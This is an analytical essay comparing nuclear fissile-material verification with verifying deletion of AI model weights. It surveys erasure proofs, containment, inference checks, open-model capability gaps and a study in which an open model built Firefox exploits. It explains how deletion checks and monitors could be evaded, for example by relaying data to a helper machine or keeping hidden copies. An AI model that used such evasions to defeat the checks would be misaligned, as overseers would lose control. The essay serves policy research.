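Making fissile material, unlike copying a file, leaves physical traces that inspectors can measure decades later. *Nuclear Archaeology*, by the physicist Steve Fetter (1993), proposed using these traces to check what states say they have produced. The most successful method works on reactors that contain graphite. As the reactor makes plutonium, neutrons also change the proportions of isotopes in the graphite's impurities, such as titanium. A laboratory can measure those proportions in a small sample, work out how many neutrons passed through the sample, and use a model of the reactor to estimate how much plutonium it made in its lifetime.

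Researchers tried this method at the Trawsfynydd power station in Wales between 1995 and 1997. They estimated that the reactor had produced 3.63 tonnes of plutonium, plus or minus 0.19 tonnes. Acton reports that the estimate was within 100 kilograms of the correct figure. That is impressive for a reactor that had run for decades, but 100 kilograms is still more than 12 significant quantities. Wood and colleagues say the method can now bring the standard error below 2 percent for a well-understood graphite reactor, and lower still for the combined output of several reactors. Of the 45 reactors that have made plutonium for weapons, 34 used graphite.

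Even a 2 percent error is a lot of material in a large programme. The nine graphite reactors at Hanford made 76.4 tonnes of plutonium, and the National Academies calculate that a 2 percent error there would be about 1.5 tonnes, or some 190 significant quantities. The method also measures only how much plutonium a reactor made, not how much of it a state later exploded, buried or hid.

Uranium is harder to account for. An enrichment plant separates uranium into a small enriched portion and a large leftover portion called tails. Inspectors could in principle measure the uranium-235 missing from the tails and infer how much enriched uranium the plant had made. But the United States alone had about 500,000 tonnes of this depleted uranium in 60,000 steel cylinders, left over from decades of enrichment for bombs, submarines and power stations, and the National Academies doubted that measuring it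 all would give a useful total. Fetter proposed a more modest test, using the ratio of uranium-234 to uranium-235 to tell whether a cylinder's contents came from making weapons-usable uranium or ordinary reactor fuel. Inspectors could test a random sample of cylinders and check the results against the plant's records.

Estimates of highly enriched uranium are less certain than estimates of plutonium, and the difference is clearest in Russia, which has never published a full account. Wood and colleagues cite independent estimates of 128 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, plus or minus 8 tonnes, and 737 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, plus or minus 120 tonnes. The 120-tonne uncertainty is larger than the total amount of highly enriched uranium that countries other than Russia and the United States have ever produced.

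Records can narrow these ranges further. Inspectors can compare a plant's production logs with its electricity use, or with old satellite photographs that show whether it was running. Forensic tests can show whether someone has recently altered a paper record, although the National Academies warn that electronic records may be impossible to authenticate. A state trying to deceive inspectors would have to make its false figures agree with several independent kinds of evidence.

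In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had extracted plutonium from spent reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained 84 grams. The plutonium it presented contained 2.4 percent of the isotope plutonium-240, but the waste from the process pointed to about 2.25 percent. The two figures should have matched if the plutonium and the waste came from the same batch. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it declared, probably kilograms of it, but could not reconstruct the full history or determine how much was missing.

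### South Africa's six weapons

South Africa is the best example of a state that gave up its nuclear weapons and let inspectors verify it. It built six simple bombs from highly enriched uranium in the 1980s, began dismantling them in July 1990, and then joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. President F. W. de Klerk publicly disclosed the programme in March 1993. The government gave the IAEA thousands of pages of records and a list of the people involved, and allowed inspectors to visit any relevant site and interview former staff.

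The IAEA easily confirmed that the declared uranium was in storage, but showing that there was no more took much longer. Inspectors used the production records to recalculate the enrichment plant's output day by day, but its operators had kept poor records of how much uranium-235 remained in the tails. South African experts calculated that this alone made the amount of uranium-235 in the enriched product uncertain by 526 kilograms. That is roughly as much as the entire declared stock, or about 21 significant quantities, from a programme that had built six bombs.

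The actual discrepancy was much smaller. The National Academies put it at less than 25 kilograms, about 5 percent of the declared stock. Part of the evidence came from samples of the tails, which contained substantially more uranium-235 than the official accounts had recorded, so less of it could have gone into weapons material. In 1993 the IAEA found the declaration consistent with the plant's history, although *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories* notes that the agency could not strictly exclude additional production. Inspectors took several more years to measure the various wastes more fully, and only then stated that all the highly enriched uranium was accounted for.

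South Africa shows that inspectors can reach high confidence, but conditions there were unusually good. The government wanted them to succeed, the programme was small and recent, and inspectors could examine the whole declared stock. The enrichment tails filled about 600 cylinders, a hundredth of the American number. Inspectors in the United States or Russia would also have to measure the material inside working warheads, and both governments closely guard the amount in each design. The National Academies expected verification to be much harder in the older nuclear powers.

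### How long hidden material lasts

Hidden fissile material decays too slowly for a treaty to outlast it. Plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapons-grade plutonium, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a stock hidden in 1955 would still contain 99.8 percent of its plutonium-239. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. The United States lost only 0.4 tonnes of plutonium to decay in fifty years, and most of that was plutonium-241, a minor isotope with a half-life of 14 years. Sealed containers of plutonium or uranium also need little or no maintenance.

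Tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases the power of many modern warheads, decays much faster than fissile material. Half of it decays in about 12 years, so less than 2 percent of the tritium that existed in 1955 remains today. Eisenhower's advisers worried that a ban on making fissile material might also cut off the American supply of tritium. According to Burr, Eisenhower replied that the Soviet Union would suffer the same loss and become less able to destroy the United States.

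A state that had hidden only plutonium could store it for centuries and still make a basic fission bomb from it. Such a bomb needs no tritium, and the United States used none in the bombs it dropped on Japan. Hidden warheads that contain tritium are harder to maintain, because tritium decays and has to be replaced regularly. The National Academies thought a state could replace it unnoticed, but the state would eventually need a new supply, which normally comes from a reactor.

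## Whether anyone can verify that weights have been deleted

No one has a method for proving to a distrustful government that a model's weights no longer exist anywhere. An inspector can confirm that a particular machine is empty, but can't rule out a copy on a machine or drive the inspector has never seen. This problem exists even if the developer never published the model.

### The copies that training leaves behind

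In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asks whether governments could still halt AI development if they came to think it too dangerous. He calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem", and his argument does not depend on weights being released or leaked.

A company that trains a dangerous model, keeps it private and then agrees to destroy it has many files to delete, on many machines. During training, many groups of chips each held a copy of the weights. The company also saved checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights at different stages, and a late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model.

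Tamper-proof logs of every file would help, but Barnett thinks someone might still extract the weights through a side channel, by inferring them from physical signals such as the hardware's power use. This is the most speculative part of his argument, because a frontier model is about a terabyte and extracting that much indirectly would probably be slow. The developer has easier ways to keep a copy, because it runs the building and employs the people who manage the machines, and companies design most of their security to stop outsiders. Inspectors who arrive after training also can't tell what left the building before they came, so a company that had deleted everything couldn't prove it.

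Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of such models, or at least monitor the developer's computers if one is trained anyway. If he is right, the point of no return for verifying that nobody has a model comes when a company trains it, before any release. MIRI researchers want governments to be able to halt AI development, so the conclusion suits them, but most of the premises are ordinary facts about how companies train models.

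A release still makes deletion much harder to verify, because inspectors then have thousands of suspects, most of whose names they don't know, instead of one main suspect. Barnett accepts that authorities might stop weights from spreading further if only a limited group has them.

Regulators who order a company to delete a model face a milder form of the problem, because they have much more power over the company than a government has over a rival state. Lance Elliot, an AI specialist, told Fortune (2023) that companies can easily reinstate deleted models because other copies probably exist. But a regulator can punish a company that it later catches using a copy, and the company knows this.

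### Proving that one machine is empty

Computer scientists have made good progress on the narrower problem of verifying deletion on a single known machine. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) describes a "proof of secure erasure", an exchange of messages that gives an inspector evidence that a device has just erased its memory.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* explains how an inspector could check that an AI server no longer holds a model's weights. The inspector finds out how much the server can store, fills all of it with random data that cannot be compressed, and then requests randomly chosen pieces of that data. A server that still held the model would not have room for all the random data. If the server can store 20 terabytes and its owner keeps a 1.5-terabyte model, 7.5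 percent of the random data will be missing. The chance that 100 random requests all avoid the missing data is 0.925^100, or about 0.04 percent.

The owner could cheat by storing the missing data on another machine and fetching it when asked. Until 2019, every software method assumed that the device had no outside help during the test, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025). Bursuc and colleagues proved that a test can work without this assumption if communication with the helper is relatively slow. In an AI server, reading local memory takes about a tenth of a microsecond and fetching data from a neighbouring server takes one or two microseconds, so in principle the inspector could detect the delay. Cankaya knows of no one who has demonstrated this between servers in a data centre. The inspector could instead disconnect the cables.

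samdorey's *Memory Wipes* estimates that wiping a server unit with Nvidia's GB200 chips takes about 24 hours, or 43 minutes if the inspector ignores the disks. But a model stored on the disks would survive a power cut, so an inspector checking for deletion would need the full 24 hours.

Successfully wiping a machine shows only that that machine was empty at that moment. The owner could have copied the weights to a portable drive beforehand and could reload them later.

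### Keeping every copy in one place

Inspectors would not need to search for copies of the weights if they knew from the start where every copy was. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests keeping the weights inside the data centre where the company trained them. Inspectors who had watched the building since before training began could later wipe every machine in it and destroy the drives, and they would have good reason to believe that no copy remained elsewhere.

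Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take one to five years to develop. Current security is not good enough. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), AI companies are unlikely to withstand attacks by well-resourced states. An international agreement would require even stronger security, because the state trying to smuggle out a copy might also host the data centre and supply its guards.

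Secure hardware could let inspectors keep track of a model as it moves between buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that run only approved system software and keep records of what they do. If every copy of a model were encrypted so that only other monitored chips could decrypt it, inspectors might be able to verify that the model had stayed contained. This is one of the few proposals that would verify possession directly.

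Using chips to verify deletion requires both sides to trust the chips, and Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break existing chips' security features. Cankaya doubts that rival states will ever trust the same complex chip. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide a malicious change in a chip by altering its chemical composition, without adding any circuitry. Arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Cankaya's design instead lets each side use its own computers, connected by glass optical parts that both sides can examine under a microscope.

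Scher and Thiergart also mention the more speculative idea of running one layer of the network in a monitored building and letting people run the rest anywhere. Nobody outside the building would have a complete model. The idea fails if outsiders can reproduce the missing layer, and someone with all the other layers might well be able to train a replacement.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the readiness of security for model weights as "medium", meaning that it still needs significant work. It rates the readiness of models that run only on particular hardware as "low", meaning that no working prototype exists.

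### Inspections, interviews and whistleblowers

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten ways to catch a state that breaks an agreement on AI, including satellite images, electricity monitoring, customs records and visits to data centres. All ten are meant to detect unauthorised training runs or data centres. A large data centre can be detected by its power use and heat, but a copy of the weights stored on an unplugged drive can't.

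Interviews and whistleblowers are more promising because people may know about a hidden copy even if no instrument can find it. They need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think both could be ready in under a year. Large rewards can persuade insiders to come forward. In 2016 three whistleblowers helped US regulators win a $415 million settlement from Merrill Lynch, and they later shared $83 million in rewards.

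Interviews and whistleblowers are more likely to expose a secret that many people have to keep. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A government would struggle to keep that many people quiet about a secret training run. But one administrator can copy a finished model, and a handful of people can run it. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that interviews and whistleblowers would reliably expose small-scale use of a frontier model. An informer who produces the file can prove that a copy exists, but a copy may exist even if nobody comes forward.

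### Checking which model a chip is running

Inspectors can learn much more about a model while someone is running it. The operator of a data centre declares which model it uses and keeps a record of requests and answers. The inspectors then rerun a random sample of the requests with the declared weights. If the answers match, the declared model very probably produced them.

Verification is harder than it sounds because the same model can give different answers to the same request. *DiFR* (2025) cites a test in which researchers sent one request to a large Chinese model 1,000 times, with deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly, sometimes enough to alter a word.

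Researchers have largely solved this problem for many common setups. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that inspectors can reproduce outputs exactly on Nvidia chips if the operator records details such as the exact weights and how many requests the chips were processing at once. The method doesn't cover software that uses one particular type of operation. Inspectors can then use the rounding errors as evidence of whether the operator used the hardware and software it declared.

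The chip could also sign each answer to certify which model produced it. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates this as feasible within two or three years if regulators require it. The underlying security features already exist in commercial data centres, but Google and Amazon do not offer them through their main services for running models, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not document any such feature.

Inspectors can check a random sample of answers instead of every one. If a fraction *p* of the answers break the rules, the chance that *n* random checks all miss them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5 percent when *p* ≈ 3/*n*. *If you can't trust then verify* (2026) uses this rule to show that 300 clean checks give 95 percent confidence that violations make up less than 1 percent of the traffic, while 10,000 clean checks lower the limit to 0.03 percent. The number of checks needed to reach a given limit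 at this confidence level doesn't depend on the size of the data centre.

These checks could reliably expose a state secretly running a banned model on a large scale. But 10,000 random checks would almost certainly miss a single dangerous conversation among 100 million. The checks also cover only the machines that inspectors monitor, and they would not reveal a copy that nobody was running.

### Why most of these tools must come first

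Most of these methods can account for copies only from the day they are introduced. A guard can search everyone who leaves a data centre, but not those who left last month. Encryption protects only the copies a company encrypts, so it doesn't stop someone who already has an unencrypted copy. Because some of the necessary technology is still years away, a government that starts work after a dangerous model appears will probably be too late to contain it.

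After a release, interviews, whistleblowers and checks on running models can still help inspectors find people or activity linked to the model, but can no longer show that inspectors know about every copy. If a model has stayed in one guarded data centre, checks there account for all its use, but once the weights are public, the same checks cover only one user among many.

Nuclear inspectors can estimate what an old reactor produced even if they arrive late, but no comparable measurement of a data centre would show how many times someone copied a file.

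### Weights and fissile material compared

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) attributes much of the IAEA's strength to physical evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the comparison with AI is limited, partly because no physical constraint stops someone from copying and distributing weights.

| | Fissile material | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest useful amount | About 8 kg of plutonium, by the IAEA's measure | One complete copy, about 1 to 1.5 terabytes for the largest open-weight models |
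| Cost of making more | Months or years of work at a reactor or enrichment plant | A drive and a few hours |
| Physical signature | Radiation, detectable at short range unless shielded | None that distinguishes a drive holding weights from any other |
| Traces of production | Isotopes in reactors and waste show roughly how much a state made | Electricity use, chips and staff can show that training took place, but not how many copies exist |
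| Records | Inspectors can check them against measured stocks | Logs list only the copies that someone recorded |
| Effect of missing 1 percent of the stock | About 1 percent of the potential bombs remain | The whole capability remains if even one copy is among the missing |

Nuclear accounting works because no one can duplicate plutonium, so if a thief takes 8 kilograms, the stock is 8 kilograms short. When a thief copies a model's weights, every file on the list is still there. Inspectors have no expected total to compare with the number of copies they find.

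The main difference between plutonium and model weights is the effect of a verification error. If a state has 100 tonnes of plutonium and inspectors miss 1 percent of it, the missing tonne is enough for about 125 weapons by the IAEA's measure, but the state has still given up the material for more than 12,000 others. If 1,000 organisations hold a model and all but one delete it, the last holder, which may be the most dangerous user, can still do everything the model makes possible and can make new copies for the other 999.

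Even if one copy remains, a holder with few chips can run the model for only a few tasks at a time, so deleting the other copies could still greatly reduce the total harm.

### The odds with many holders

If each of *N* holders independently deletes its copy with probability *q* < 1, the chance that every copy is deleted is *q*ᴺ, which falls exponentially as *N* grows.

Suppose each holder independently has a 99.9 percent chance of deleting its copy, a higher rate of compliance than most laws can expect. With 10 holders, the chance that every copy disappears is 99 percent. With 1,000 holders, it is about 37 percent, and on average one copy survives. With 10,000 holders, it is about 1 in 22,000, and on average ten copies survive. For a government to have a 95 percent chance of removing every copy from 10,000 holders, each holder's chance of failing to delete could be no more than about 1 in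 195,000.

The 0.999 figure is an illustration, since nobody has measured how many people would delete a model when told to. Holders also differ in how likely they are to comply. A company that depends on government contracts will almost certainly delete its copy, but an intelligence agency or a volunteer archivist may be very unlikely to. If one holder is certain to refuse, the chance of complete deletion is zero.

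Holders' decisions also aren't really independent. A well-publicised prosecution could frighten many of them into deleting their copies at once, while a rumour that a rival state had kept the model could persuade many to keep theirs. If holders tend to comply or refuse together, the chance that all comply is higher than the formula gives for the same average rate. If they all make the same choice, that chance stays at 99.9 percent for any number of holders, but in the other 0.1 percent of cases every copy survives.

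The calculation also leaves out new copies that people make while the government is collecting the old ones, and it counts a forgotten file on a broken laptop the same as one in a weapons laboratory. Even so, at least one copy of a widely downloaded model will probably survive unless the rate of compliance is implausibly high. The formula gives only the chance that everyone has deleted the model, and the government would have no way to confirm it if they had.

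### Starting with incomplete verification

One reply is that nuclear verification was also weak at first and improved with practice. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of a weaker one. International inspectors started with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

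The early systems had serious gaps. The IAEA concentrated on sites that states had declared and repeatedly failed to find secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, which persuaded governments to strengthen the system considerably. Mauricio Baker knows of no major failure by the strongest systems since then, though he knows of only a few serious attempts to cheat them. For AI, he advises setting up a limited system early and giving inspectors the legal powers to close its gaps quickly when governments become willing.

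That is good advice for monitoring data centres and training runs, as Baker intended, but it is less reassuring about stored weights. When inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme, they could still find and destroy buildings and equipment. If someone copies a model while monitoring is weak, stronger monitoring later won't remove the copy or show how many others were made from it. An incomplete system can still be useful for models that haven't been trained yet, because inspectors could track those from the beginning.

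A stronger reply is that governments can agree on how they use a model without agreeing on who has it. The great powers did something similar with nuclear weapons. They never solved the problem of hidden fissile material that had troubled negotiators in 1955, but the United States and the Soviet Union later limited the weapons they kept ready for use, which inspectors and satellites could count. For two decades, American inspectors stood outside a Soviet and later Russian missile factory and X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile, which they could do without knowing how much plutonium the country had.

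An agreement on AI could likewise let both sides keep a model but forbid them from offering it widely until they had reduced its risks to an acceptable level. Cankaya suggests a list of approved models and a list of forbidden uses, such as fraud or helping unauthorised people with work related to biological weapons. Inspectors would then look for banned activity in data centres and would not have to prove that a file no longer existed.

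Such checks could work without catching every violation. As Cankaya explains, a state that wants to cheat secretly has reason to hold back if the chance of detection, multiplied by what it would lose if caught, is greater than its expected gain. If it would lose ten times what it would gain, a detection rate above 10 percent is enough. This can deter a government that wants to keep the agreement alive, but not a terrorist group with its own copy, or a government that no longer cares about being caught and can start running the model as soon as it has loaded the file.

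Scale also limits these methods, because Baker and colleagues designed them for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They acknowledge that a frontier model may be dangerous on far fewer chips. For harms that require computing on the larger scale, an agreement on how models are used could replace much of the control that governments lose over who has the weights. It would mostly not cover a small group running a stolen or published model on its own machines.

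## Whether a released model becomes less dangerous with time

An agreement on how states use a model does little about a small group running its own copy, but that copy may not stay dangerous. Capability decay is the claim that a released model matters less over time because newer models and better defences overtake it. If this were true of every dangerous model, governments could wait for the danger to pass, and no one would need to recall the copies or prove that they were gone.

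Whether a released model becomes less dangerous with time depends on the kind of harm. Competitive harm, such as breaking into a well-maintained computer network, depends on being ahead of the defender, so it shrinks as defences improve. Threshold harm needs only a fixed level of ability. A model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen can still do so after someone trains a better one.

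### Why the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the biggest developers tend to keep their lead even as their older abilities spread. In their model, a developer that invests *i* dollars in computing gets a level of performance *p*:

*p = fₐ(fₕ(i))*

The inner function, *fₕ*, turns dollars into computing operations and improves as hardware gets cheaper. The outer function, *fₐ*, turns operations into performance and improves as researchers find better training methods.

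These improvements have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. Training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given sum buys more performance each year, so the developer with the most money reaches each new ability first. That developer stays ahead unless performance reaches a level beyond which further improvement is small or useless.

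Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and that better methods halved the computing needed for one image-recognition task every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost of reaching a given level of performance by a factor of about 3.6 each year. At that pace, a training run that cost $100 million would cost $28 million a year later and about $2 million after three years. Language models may have followed a similar path. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

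Publishing a model's weights spares everyone the cost of training it, so the access effect arrives in a day instead of over several years. The performance effect still continues. The leaders' next model will be better than the released one, and defenders can use it to find flaws in their software before attackers find them with the released model. Meanwhile, companies and governments learn what the new attacks look like and prepare for them, so on this argument a released model is most dangerous on the day it comes out.

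Anthropic tried to give defenders such a lead in 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits, meaning working attacks on software flaws, from start to finish without human help. Anthropic gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing, and they used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

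In August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which also has strong abilities of this kind, so the defenders' head start lasted less than five months. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in presenting Glasswing as a success. The figure of 10,000 also doesn't measure how many flaws the defenders fixed or missed. But it is good evidence that a few months with a better model can be useful.

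### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the defenders' head start an "adaptation buffer". This is the time between a frontier model gaining an ability and that ability becoming widely available. During the buffer, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

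Toner argues against Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who propose keeping dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking chips, securing weights and building safeguards into models. She shares their fear of catastrophic attacks but thinks no barrier will be permanent as costs fall. She imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, until inspectors have to watch everyone with a large plot of land because soil contains a little uranium. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, nuclear controls were enormously costly, and were somewhat enforceable only because the weapons depend on a scarce physical material.

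Toner separates two aims that a policy can have. A frontier target concerns the best models of the day, whatever they can do, and one example is limiting how many companies can build the largest computing clusters. A fixed-capability target concerns a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid or engineer smallpox, which becomes cheaper and easier to get every year. Toner groups hacking with biological weapons, but a power company can raise the skill an attacker needs by improving its security, whereas no one can make people resistant to smallpox nearly as fast.

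For cybersecurity, her suggestions include training the people who run critical infrastructure, building the best models into defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, she mentions screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks sooner and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, make a similar case for reducing the harm an AI ability causes at a given level of spread. They point out that controlling who develops and gets AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

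An adaptation buffer is the time before attackers get the model, so a release ends it. Capability decay concerns what happens afterwards. A society that has used the buffer well may have little to fear from the release, but one that hasn't must build its defences while under attack. Tse and colleagues say that whether a model's risk is acceptable depends on how much harm society can absorb when the developer releases it. A model that is too dangerous to release today could therefore be safe enough to release in three years, but a developer that releases it too early can't undo the release.

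Toner doubts that the strategy would work if AI advanced very quickly and several new threats arrived within a few years. Even with a single threat, the buffer could be too short or the preparations too difficult. She still prefers the strategy to attempting permanent restriction, and suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying open releases and forecasting dangerous abilities sooner.

### Whether defenders act in time

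In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) describes a head start in which a developer gives selected defenders a model now and publishes it later. The head start works only if those defenders put protection in place before the model is published and before skilled attackers get an equivalent one by another route, such as theft or a foreign release.

Suppose that defenders finish at a rate of *μ* per year and attackers find a substitute at a rate of *λ* per year, each with a constant chance at every moment. The probability that the defenders finish first is then:

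*P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))*

In Commey's baseline, *λ* is 0.95, so attackers need a little over a year on average. With a five-month head start, a browser maker that takes three months on average to protect its users (*μ* = 4) would have a 71 percent chance of finishing in time, and a hospital network that takes a year (*μ* = 1) would have a 29 percent chance. With two weeks, the chances would fall to 14 percent and 4 percent. Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The value of *λ* is assumed, not measured, but the difference between two weeks and five months would remain large for most plausible values.

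Withholding a model can also slow down defenders. In the same baseline, a skilled attacker has a 61 percent chance of finding a substitute within a year, while an ordinary defender, such as a volunteer who maintains free software, has only a 50 percent chance. Publishing the model would therefore improve the defender's access more than the skilled attacker's. It would improve access most for casual attackers, who have few other ways to get such a model. Commey finds that either withholding or publishing can be better, depending on the assumptions.

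### How far behind open models are

Researchers have measured the gap between open and closed models in several ways. Raschka counts back from the release of an open model's weights to the first day that a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on an index of general ability. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, it matched the score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no stronger open model had appeared, so the gap had grown to 93 days. In his examples of earlier open models, the gap at release was 71 to 130 days. Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December, was 175 days behind.

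The research group Epoch AI measures the gap between open and closed models on its own index of general ability. Its *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI puts the second gap at eight points on the index, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla estimates a gap of 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that each kind of model can complete, measured by how long they take people.

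Estimates for hacking are mostly longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, uses two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. The other is a series of simulated networks that the model has to break into and move through. The best documented is a corporate network of about 20 machines, which takes 32 steps to attack and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

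On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On the corporate network, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The institute gives less weight to the network results because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and the networks have no staff trying to stop the attack. In similar tests of models released between January and September 2025, it had found a gap of six to ten months.

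Three months later, Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 scored as well on Epoch AI's cyber index as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The index combines about fifteen tests that mostly measure how well a model can build exploits.

| Measurement | Ability tested | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best open models since January | 4 months on average |
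| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | Open models as a group | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, mainly exploits | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |

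Part of the difference comes from what the tests measure. A developer can catch up on general questions and coding before it catches up on long cyberattacks, which require a model to keep to a plan for many hours. The tests also cover different models. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after both hacking studies, so its short gap on general tests doesn't show that the hacking gap has closed.

The gap also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, then suddenly shrinks. If a new open model appeared every 100 days and each was 64 days behind at release, the gap would vary between 64 and 164 days and average 114. Closed models also improve in jumps, and a six-month gap is a bigger difference in ability when it includes one. In April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the institute saw some of the largest increases in hacking ability it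 has ever measured, and it warned that its results did not predict whether open models would soon match them.

Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap longer than these figures. AISI did not tune its set-up to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly and overstated the gap.

### What a short gap changes

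A lead of three to seven months is long enough to find and fix many flaws in a major program, but too short for most hospitals to replace old equipment or for a government to train everyone who runs a power station. The lead would have to be several years to cover the slower preparations on Toner's list, unless governments had started them well before the first dangerous model appeared.

When Kimi K3.1 Pro falls behind, attackers can also download its successor, so its decline does not reduce what they can do. Defenders have to stay ahead of the best open model available at any time, which keeps improving.

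Some people conclude that restricting closed models is now pointless. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that it is too late to keep these abilities from malicious users. This goes a little too far, because Project Glasswing shows that defenders can do something useful in a few months. A short gap between closed and open-weight models weakens the case for permanent restriction much more than the case for a brief delay.

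### Competitive harm: EternalBlue and WannaCry

The leak of a hacking tool called EternalBlue is a useful precedent because a fix was available before the tool became public. The US National Security Agency had developed EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in how Windows computers share files. Microsoft published a fix on 14 March 2017. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted the tool online, and no one could recall it.

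On 12 May, 59 days after the fix, an attack called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread between unpatched computers, locking files and demanding payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. In June, another attack, NotPetya, used the same tool along with other methods and caused about $10 billion in damage, according to a White House estimate. In August 2018, nearly 17 months after the fix, a variant of WannaCry halted production at the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC.

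EternalBlue became less dangerous only as fast as owners updated their machines. A hospital that hadn't installed the fix was still vulnerable. Even a small proportion of late updates can leave many targets. Firefox has about 200 million users, so if 99 percent install a fix promptly, two million remain exposed.

A model should lose its value to attackers more slowly than a single exploit does. The exploit EternalBlue depended on one flaw, so it stopped working against any computer that installed the update fixing that flaw. A model can look for another flaw, or study the update to find out what was wrong with the old version. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this with GLM-5.3 and Firefox in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code some time before users receive them, and anyone can read the changes in the meantime.

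Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to attack each of six versions of Firefox, using only information that was public when that version came out. It succeeded against all six, for about $1,000 each. The resulting web page would copy files from the computer of anyone who visited it. Neither Z.ai nor any other company providing the model stopped the work. This supports Chmura's expectation in April that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase, though the researchers attacked only their own test machines.

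For the latest versions, the model also needed a second flaw that no one had published. It found one, more than five months after Project Glasswing began. Defenders with stronger models had therefore either missed or not fixed a flaw that an open model could find. Mozilla fixed it after the researchers reported it. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, which suggests that good defences can hold off a current open model, at least for a while. The researchers warn that better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

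The experiment also suggests that browser developers could reduce the danger by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. Firefox and Chrome already update weekly, but the fastest attack took 12 hours. Developers could keep fixes private until they are ready to send them out. That would make an open model less useful for attacking browsers, even if every copy of it remained available.

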